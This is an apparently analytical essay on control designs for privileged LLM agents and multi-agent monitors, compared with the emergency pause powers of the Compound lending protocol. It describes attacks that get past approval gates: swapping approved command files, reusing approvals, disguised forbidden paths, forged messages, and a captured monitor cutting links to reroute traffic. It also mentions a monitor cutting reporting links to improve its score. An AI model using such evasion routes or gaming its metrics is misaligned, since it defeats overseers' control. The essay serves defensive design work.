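*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes and evaluates a smaller design from September 2026 that controls what an AI agent may do to a computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate checks it against 17 written rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an independent auditor regularly reviews the log. Jing compares this to imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

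The planner is a language model, but the gate is ordinary code. When the gate approves a file of commands, it records a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character would change the hash. The executor computes the hash again just before running the file and stops if the two differ. It also marks the approval as used, so nobody can use it twice.

Jing added both protections after attacks on earlier versions succeeded. In one version, an agent could get approval for a harmless file, swap in a harmful one and run it. Checking the file's contents before running it raised the share of blocked attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version let agents reuse old approvals and blocked 77.8% of attempts. Making each approval valid for a single use raised that to 100%. Design reviews had found neither flaw, which is a good reason to test any such system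 with attacks before relying on it.

In the main test, Jing tried 117 disguised versions of forbidden commands, such as a path to a protected file written in an unusual form. Without protection, 115 succeeded. A simple gate that checked the text of each command reduced this to 51, and the full four-role design reduced it to 36. Adding a sandbox, in which the operating system itself limits what the agent can change, left nine, or 7.7%. As Jing acknowledges, the sandbox stopped three quarters of the attacks that had passed all four roles, so the headline fall from 98.3% to 7.7% is weak evidence of what separation of duties achieves by itself.

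The figure of nine also comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect. But none of these five was among the attacks the model had predicted would work, so the close agreement between the percentages is partly luck. One of the five deleted a file on another disk, which the sandbox should have prevented.

The complete system refused six of 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1%. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of the six. They failed because the sandbox let the agent write to fewer places than the gate's rules did, so engineers should be able to avoid most of these failures by making the two sets of limits match.

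Jing also tested whether it was enough to tell a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, let through between 90% and 100% of the disguised attacks. However, Jing counted every request for human approval as granted, so the result shows what happens when nobody is supervising and overstates the danger when a careful person reads each request.

All these tests ran on one Windows computer, and the attacker controlled only the agent that proposed actions. Jing did not test what happens when the gate or auditor is compromised, or when agents collude. None of the tests involved cutting links between agents.

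### One request to isolate the reader

Jing's four roles could also control a monitor's power over links. Suppose the monitor of the four-agent software team finds a hidden instruction in message 212, which the reader sent to the coder. The monitor proposes the action, so it takes the role Jing calls the planner. It asks for permission to remove the link from the reader to the coder for 30 minutes and gives message 212 as the reason.

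The gate checks that message 212 exists and came from the reader, that no other agent is currently isolated, and that the request doesn't cut off anyone on a list of protected members. It does not judge whether the message is malicious. If the request passes, the gate approves that exact command. The executor checks the approval, deletes the pair (reader, coder) from $\Lambda$, the set of permitted links, and marks the approval as used. To cut off the tester as well, the monitor would have to make a new request.

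The auditor later opens message 212 to see whether it contained an instruction. If it contained only ordinary documentation, the auditor reports a false positive. By then the 30 minutes may have passed and the link may be working again, but the report can still keep the monitor from repeating its mistake.

The auditor needs a complete log to do this. In Jing's early version, two programs writing to the log at the same time lost about 10% of the records, and eight lost 31%. At those rates, a busy team could easily lose the record of an isolation without anyone trying to hide it. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

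The next table shows what an attacker could do after capturing one or two roles. It assumes that the monitor and the gate each sign their part of a request with a secret key, and that an honest executor acts only if both signatures are valid.

| Captured | What the attacker could do | What would still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Request harmful cuts that satisfy the rules, or ignore a compromised agent | The gate's rules, and later the auditor |
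| Gate | Refuse every justified cut | The gate can't start a cut, and the refusals appear in the log |
| Auditor | Approve bad decisions afterwards, or accuse an honest monitor | The auditor can't change any links |
| Executor | Cut any link immediately | Only the auditor, after the cut |
| Monitor and gate | Cut any link, with valid signatures | Only the auditor, after the cut |
| Monitor and auditor | Make harmful cuts within the rules, and report them as justified | The gate's rules |
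| Gate and auditor | Keep a compromised agent connected and hide the refusals | They can't cut any links |

The executor is the most dangerous role for an attacker to capture alone, because it controls the links. Dividing the duties keeps that control but moves it into a component that needs no judgement and never has to read the agents' messages, which makes that component harder to deceive. A short program that checks two signatures and edits a list is also much easier to secure than a language model that reads everything an attacker sends it.

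The gate's rules determine how much a captured monitor can do. If only one agent may be isolated at a time, the attacker could still stop all the work by isolating the coder. The list of protected members is more useful here than the limit on numbers, because if the coder is on it, the monitor needs a person's approval to cut the coder off.

Separating these powers protects much better against harmful action than against harmful inaction. To isolate a compromised agent, the monitor, the gate and the executor must all work. If each fails independently 5% of the time, isolation succeeds with probability $0.95^3$, or about 86%. Roughly one compromised agent in seven would keep its links, compared with one in twenty if the monitor could act alone.

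### The case for a single decision

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues against dividing decisions among many checkpoints. Companies already have separate systems that control network connections, identities and passwords, the machines that programs run on, and access to data. Each has its own rules and only part of the information. An agent might read a confidential document, which the data system permits, and then e-mail someone outside the company, which the network system permits. Neither step breaks a rule, but together they can leak the document.

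Tallam's design, published in June 2026, therefore has one component, the reasoning plane, make every decision. When an agent proposes an action, the reasoning plane considers the agent's plan, everything the agent has done in the session and the chain of people and agents that gave it its authority. The reasoning plane can allow or refuse the action, pause it, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, postpone it or undo it. It then sends a separate order to each of the network, identity, machine and data systems and records the decision. These four systems, also called planes, carry out their orders and no longer decide for themselves.

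The request to isolate the reader shows why this is attractive. Suppose the evidence is split across three logs. The network log records the reader opening an unfamiliar web page, the message log records it sending the coder an odd command, and the file log records the coder opening the password file. Three checkpoints with one log each might find nothing worth reporting, but a single component with all three has a good chance of recognising the attack.

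Tallam's design would also isolate the reader more completely. One decision could block its messages, cancel its credentials, stop its program and close the folder it shares with the coder. In the four-role example, the executor deletes only the message link, so the hidden instruction could still reach the coder through the folder.

But if an attacker captures the reasoning plane and orders it to isolate the coder, the same thoroughness helps the attacker. The other four systems carry out the reasoning plane's orders without judging them, and the reasoning plane also writes the first version of the record. Tallam assumes that the reasoning plane is trustworthy and excludes its capture from the threats that the design addresses. The design never lets an agent's authority exceed that of anyone in the chain that delegated it, but the reasoning plane calculates this limit, so a captured one could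 ignore it. In the four-role example, the gate would block the coder's isolation unless a person approved it, because the coder is on the protected list.

A subtler request would get past both designs. An attacker could use a captured monitor to request isolation of the tester, which is not on the protected list. The gate would approve the request because it satisfies the gate's rules, and the coder's work would go untested until the link is restored or the auditor notices.

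Tallam objects to dividing the evidence, whereas the four-role design divides the steps of a decision. Its monitor could still see all three logs before proposing a cut. The remaining disagreement is about whether any other component should be able to refuse the cut. I think one must be able to, because isolation is a dangerous power, and a gate with a few fixed rules adds little overhead and still works when the component with the widest view has been compromised.

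Neither side has tested the other's claim. Tallam built the core of the reasoning plane, which calculated permissions correctly in every trial and took only microseconds per decision. Tallam left tests on agents under attack to others.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, comes close to combining the two positions. One layer of software proposes an action, another decides, a third issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies it before the action is carried out. Goujon reports no measurements. The deciding layer can still widen what agents are allowed to do without any other layer's consent, so an attacker would still gain the most by taking control of that layer.

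### When the roles fail together

Dividing a decision helps most when the roles make different mistakes. Suppose the gate were a second AI model that reviewed the monitor's evidence. Let $f$ be the chance that the monitor wrongly judges a harmless agent to be compromised, $g$ the chance that the reviewer makes the same mistake, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

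$$P = fg + \rho\sqrt{f(1-f)\,g(1-g)}.$$

If $f$ and $g$ are both 5% and the errors are independent, $P$ is 0.25%, so the reviewer prevents 19 of every 20 wrongful isolations. With a correlation of 0.5, $P$ rises to 2.6%, and the reviewer prevents about half. With a correlation of 1, the reviewer prevents none. Ruan and Zhang warn that the correlation approaches 1 when several checkers run on the same model, and recommend using models from different companies.

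In the experiment in which models labelled transcripts of Claude's refusals, five Claude models chose the wrong label in 62% to 86% of judgements, so having one of them review another would have left many errors in place. Models from other developers were wrong in 1% to 14%. The researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude tends to defend, and a different set might have exposed a weakness that the other models share.

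Jing's tests also suggest that models from different companies fail in different ways. One model treated "please execute this" as permission, while the other two asked for confirmation even before some harmless deletions. When Jing gave a model the same case five times, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, even with the setting that should make answers most repeatable. Asking the same model several times can average out this random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

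A gate made of ordinary code does not share a model's errors, but it can enforce only the rules that somebody wrote down, and it is easy to mislead. Suppose an attacker forges message 212 so that it appears to come from the coder. The monitor reads the malicious message and proposes cutting off the coder. The gate confirms that the message is in the log, the executor runs exactly the command that the gate approved, and the auditor finds the malicious text where the monitor reported it. The hash proves that nobody changed the command, but it cannot show whether the coder wrote the message. The team therefore loses an honest coder even though all four roles worked correctly.

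Adding a fifth role that reads the same log would not help. The gate or the auditor needs evidence from another source, such as the coder's own record of what it sent or a signature that only the coder can produce. Goujon likewise states that the model's guarantees hold only if intact components confirm the information that reaches the deciding layer.

### How long approval takes

The software in these designs adds little delay. Jing's gate could look up a recent approval in less than a millisecond, even in a log of 50,000 lines. People are much slower. The person on duty might take ten minutes to answer, and a hidden instruction can reach the whole team in that time.

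Jing's gate refuses a request if nobody answers it before it expires. This is sensible when an agent asks to delete a file, because the file is kept. But when a monitor asks to isolate a compromised agent, the same rule leaves that agent connected all night if the person on duty is asleep. Tallam's design has a similar problem. The whole action fails if any system that must respond can't carry out its order, so a fault in the file system could leave the reader's messages unblocked. Both designs need a different default for isolation.

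Whether to isolate first and ask later depends on how often the monitor is right. Let $r$ be the share of its requests that are justified, $H_c$ the harm a compromised agent does while the team waits for an answer, and $H_w$ the harm of losing a harmless agent for the same period. Acting immediately is better when

$$r\,H_c > (1-r)\,H_w.$$

In the earlier example of a team with 1,000 agents, the monitor flagged five compromised agents and ten harmless ones, so $r$ is one third. The monitor should then act first only if ten minutes with a compromised agent would do more than twice as much harm as ten minutes without a harmless one. That is probably true for a reader agent with access to passwords, but probably not for an agent that only formats reports.

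A good compromise is to let the monitor cut a link for up to ten minutes on its own and require approval for anything longer. The gate must also limit the total time, or a captured monitor could keep an agent isolated by making a new ten-minute cut whenever the last one ended. Compound, a blockchain lending service, faced the same problem of slow approval in an emergency and gave a guardian the power to pause parts of the service but not to restart them.

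### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers one part of this problem, people's power to intervene. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what these people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

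The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and the safety of critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. A monitor for a team of coding agents would normally fall outside both annexes. A monitor that only defends a power company's network against intruders would probably fall outside them too, because under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A team of agents that screens job applicants would normally be covered, and the people overseeing it would need to be able to stop the whole team, including its monitor.

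Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. The EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 14 is in the second, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards companies need were late, and most are still unfinished.

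Article 14 does not require separation of duties in general. A single monitor could propose, approve, carry out and record every isolation and still comply, provided that people could effectively oversee and stop it. Only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features need at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Under a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, systems should also have, where appropriate, built-in limits that they cannot override. A gate outside the monitor's control would be one way to provide them.

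The requirement to halt in a safe state is harder to meet for a monitor that controls links than for most software, because restoring every link can be unsafe, and so can leaving every cut in place.

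## Compound's pause guardian, which can stop but not restart

Compound is a lending service made up of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. People deposit digital tokens to earn interest, and others borrow those tokens after putting up different ones as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may trigger a liquidation, in which the borrower's collateral is sold to cover the loan. Compound held $18.5 billion in deposits in October 2021, according to its newsletter (Compound, 2021).

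Holders of a token called COMP vote on changes to the programs. Under the original system described in Compound's documentation, every change takes at least a week. A proposal waits two days for review, and then voting lasts three days. If it wins a majority and at least 400,000 votes, it waits two more days before taking effect, so that people who dislike it can withdraw their money first.

A week is too slow to stop a theft in progress. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collected 705 attacks and failures on blockchains and examined 52 emergency interventions in detail. Small groups of keyholders typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes. Appointed committees typically took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Because votes are so slow, Compound also has a pause guardian, which can act without one.

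### What the guardian can stop

The token holders choose the guardian, which is a multisig, an account that acts only when enough of its keyholders sign. *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) proposes paying seven signers $1,500 a month each, alongside two security companies that serve without pay. The signers run an emergency drill every quarter.

In the original system, the guardian can switch off four functions: depositing, borrowing, transferring deposits between users and liquidating loans. It can't stop people from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans, and it can't switch anything back on. Gauntlet (2023), a company that advises lending services on risk, notes that only an ordinary vote can do that.

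An attacker who stole enough keys to control the multisig could halt new loans for a week or more, but couldn't transfer anyone's deposit or rewrite the rules. If the honest signers had closed a function because of a flaw, the attacker also couldn't reopen it to exploit the flaw.

The guardian can act quickly but has limited powers, and the more dangerous ones belong to the voters, who can do almost anything, though only slowly. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Comet Smart Contracts* (2022), an audit of Compound's newer system, lists several ways a vote could in theory take users' money, such as approving a malicious upgrade. Compound relies on the waiting period and the number of voters to prevent this.

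A pause can still move losses from one person to another. Suppose somebody borrows $75 against collateral worth $100, and the collateral falls to $60 while liquidations are paused. The borrower can default, leaving the lenders $15 short. A borrower who controlled the guardian could arrange this without transferring any tokens.

### The fault that no emergency power covered

On 29 September 2021, Proposal 62 changed how Compound distributes COMP rewards to its users. A mistake in the new code let some users claim far more than they were due. The proposal had passed by 729,781 votes to 0 and gone through the full review and waiting period. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev et al., 2026) observes that a waiting period helps only if somebody notices the problem and somebody has the power to stop the change.

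The guardian could not help, because claiming rewards was not one of the four functions it could pause. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner: "There are no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution." He estimated that at worst 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million, could be lost. On 1 October, *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) reported that Leshner was asking recipients to return the money and threatening those who didn't.

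The estimate was too low, presumably because more COMP flowed into the faulty program from a separate program that held most of the rewards. By 14 October, users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, about 200,000 were still missing, and another 130,000 had been exposed but not claimed. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* values the returned tokens at about $50 million. At that price, the fault paid out about $110 million and put about $150 million at risk.

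The repair took nine days. Within hours of the discovery, a developer submitted Proposal 63 to turn off the rewards temporarily. Voters approved it, but the developer withdrew it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software. Proposal 64 fixed the fault without breaking that software. It took effect on 8 October according to Compound, or a day later according to Blockworks.

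When The Block published its article, users had claimed about 168,000 COMP. The final total was about 363,000, so users claimed about 195,000 more, worth about $60 million, after the fault was public. A guardian that could pause reward claims might have prevented most of that loss, but it could not have recovered the tokens already claimed.

Elem and Talmon's formula for the expected cost of an emergency power helps to explain what went wrong:

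$$\text{Cost} = C + \sum_h P_h\,(T\,D_h + B)$$

Here $C$ is the downside of having to trust whoever holds the power, $P_h$ is the chance of emergency $h$, $T$ is the time needed to contain it, $D_h$ is the damage per hour, and $B$ is the disruption from the intervention. For a pause on reward claims, $B$ would have been fairly small, because most users would only have had to wait for a bonus. Without a pause, $T$ was nine days instead of about an hour.

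But the formula counts $B$ once, however long the pause lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be true for pauses of a few hours, but under Compound's original rule a mistaken pause lasts at least a week, 112 times as long as 90 minutes. The slow restart does little harm only because users can still withdraw and repay during the pause.

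Compound could have reduced the damage from Proposal 62, while keeping the one-way rule, by giving the guardian broader powers. Its list of functions that the guardian could stop left out reward claims. If the guardian had been able to stop everything except withdrawals and repayments, it could have paused the claims and still let users repay their loans and withdraw their funds.

Emergency powers that expire can leave a similar gap. Balancer, a blockchain exchange, let its team pause each trading pool only during a fixed period. According to Elem and Talmon, when an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the pools still within that period but could not pause the older ones.

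### A newer guardian with fewer limits

Compound III, the newer system, drops both of the original limits on the guardian.

| Guardian's power | Original system | Compound III |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new loans | Yes | Yes |
| Stop liquidations | Yes | Yes |
| Stop withdrawals | Never | Yes |
| Resume a paused function | No, only a vote can | Yes |

According to Compound's *Governance* documentation, both the guardian and the voters can use the command that turns each pause on or off. ChainSecurity's description of the code suggests why withdrawals are no longer protected from pauses. Users borrow and withdraw through the same function, so stopping new loans also traps deposits. A guardian that can trap deposits must be able to release them quickly, so it was sensible to let it lift pauses too.

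Compound used this broader power in November 2025, when a token called sdeUSD fell to $0.86 while Compound still valued it at $1.06. Anyone allowed to borrow more than 81% of Compound's valuation could have profited by taking the loan and abandoning the collateral. The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* reports that Compound stopped borrowing and withdrawals in three markets but still let users deposit and repay. Two markets reopened about a day later, on 6 November, after a vote on new risk settings took effect, while the third was still closed. By then deUSD, the token behind sdeUSD, had fallen from a dollar to about three cents, so the pause was well justified.

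The next emergency, which lasted longer, began on 18 April 2026, when an attacker stole about $292 million of a token called rsETH and used some of it as collateral for loans on Compound. The theft began at 17:35 UTC, according to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), and Compound had paused three markets by 19:07. A committee usually takes about that long to act, but *How DeFi Governance Liquidated the KelpDAO Hacker’s Collateral on Compound* (SanSights, 2026) describes the attacker borrowing within minutes of the theft. The pause probably came too late to prevent those loans, though it could still prevent others.

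The pause also trapped people who had nothing to do with the theft. KPK's *rsETH Exploit* (2026) describes how KPK, which manages money for Balancer, received an alert at 18:54 and prepared to withdraw a deposit from Compound, but the pause took effect first. Balancer held no rsETH, yet its money was stuck for up to nine days. KPK had withdrawn it without loss by 27 April. KPK did not object to the freeze and considered the deposit protected by it.

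The guardian could have reopened the markets itself, but Gauntlet's *Supply cap Recommendations for rsETH on USDC,wstETH, and WETH Comets on Mainnet* (2026) said new borrowing would resume only after a vote barred further deposits of rsETH. Compound has since considered an upgrade, proposed by the developers WOOF!, that would let it pause one kind of collateral at a time. This might spare bystanders like Balancer.

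### How a power to stop can grow

The April theft also led voters to give the multisig a power beyond stopping. Compound's *Update rsETH Price Feeds on WETH and wstETH Markets (Mainnet)* (2026), which took effect on 29 April, let it set the price of rsETH in two markets without delay. According to SanSights, use of this power on 9 May made the attacker's loans eligible for liquidation, and a separate recovery group repaid them and took collateral worth $29 million. The group used the collateral to help replace what the attacker had stolen.

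The result was good, but an attacker who had taken control of the multisig that week could have used the same power to liquidate honest borrowers. Critics objected that a few insiders were deciding who kept the money. Voters later removed the power through a 20 May proposal, Compound's *Return rsETH Price Feeds on WETH and wstETH Markets (Mainnet)* (2026).

The multisig's power to cancel proposals will last much longer. Until February 2030, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) lets it cancel any that it considers malicious or unsound. This would have been useful against Proposal 62 if somebody had spotted the mistake. But a captured multisig could pause the service and then try to cancel any proposal to restart it or appoint a new guardian. Separation of duties would give the powers to pause and to cancel to different groups.

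The voters may also be less independent than they seem. Madhwal and colleagues studied 52 organisations that govern themselves by token votes, and in the median one, a single representative held about 42% of the delegated voting power. Requiring a vote can therefore amount to asking one or two people, though this doesn't mean that anyone has captured those votes.

### A monitor that may cut links but not add them

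A monitor of AI agents could follow Compound's original rule by removing links but never adding or restoring them. A person, or a simple program with its own key, would have to restore them. If $\Lambda$ is the set of links that people have approved, and $P$ is a set of protected links that the monitor may never cut, then whatever the monitor does, the remaining set $\Lambda'$ satisfies

$$P \subseteq \Lambda' \subseteq \Lambda.$$

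The right-hand side means a captured monitor can't open a new path. If people never approved a link from the reader to an agent that makes payments, the attacker can't create one. The attacker also can't reconnect a compromised agent that somebody has already isolated.

However, an attacker can redirect messages by cutting links alone. Suppose the planner, reader, coder and tester can all write to one another over 12 one-way links, and the reader is compromised. If the monitor cuts the six links among the other three, they can reach one another only through the reader. If they respond by passing messages through the reader, it can read and alter everything they send one another. In a team of $n$ agents this takes $(n-1)(n-2)$ cuts, or 42 of the 56 links among eight agents, so a cap on removals would be a good defence. The rule also has to cover other software that reacts to a cut, as GitHub's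 failover program did when it added new connections because an old one had broken.

A system can let someone restore links without a week-long vote. The blockchain Base gives tokens issued on it separate roles for pausing and resuming, so that more people can hold the power to pause. Resuming is likewise the more sensitive power in Gearbox, another lending service, according to its *Pausable/Unpausable admin* documentation. For a team of agents, one person on duty could hold the power to resume and reconnect a harmless agent within minutes.

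The power to stop but not restart suits an automated monitor, because software is fast enough to stop an attack and restarting is usually less urgent. After the April theft, a user in the forum discussion Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026) complained that human guardians were too slow and called for software agents that could halt withdrawals on their own. Such agents would be safer if they couldn't also resume withdrawals.

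### When the cut is the harm

The one-way rule assumes that stopping is the safer mistake, which isn't always true. Suppose the tester discovers that the coder's program deletes customers' records, but the monitor cuts the tester's link to the planner before the report arrives. The monitor has obeyed the rule because it only removed a link, yet the faulty program goes to customers. The rule also prevents the monitor from restoring the link, and the person who could restore it doesn't know that a report is missing. The lack of complaints looks like good news, as in the example of the monitor that cut reporting links to improve its score.

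Compound's original system never let the guardian block withdrawals or repayments, which suggests a remedy. The equivalent for an AI agent is a link to a person outside the team, and that link belongs in $P$. The monitor could then silence the tester within the team, but the tester could still report the deleted records to that person.

A compromised agent could misuse this link to deceive people or flood them with false reports. The link should therefore lead only to people, carry plain text and allow few messages. If a monitor isolates 15 agents and each may send one report an hour, a person who spends five minutes on each report needs 75 minutes to read an hour's worth. The limit would have to be lower, or a second person would have to help.

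The protected link also has to be separate from the agent's ordinary links. In Compound III, borrowing and withdrawing share a function, so the guardian can't stop one without the other. If an agent's reports and its messages to teammates pass through a gateway that can only block all of its traffic or none, isolating the agent will block its reports too.
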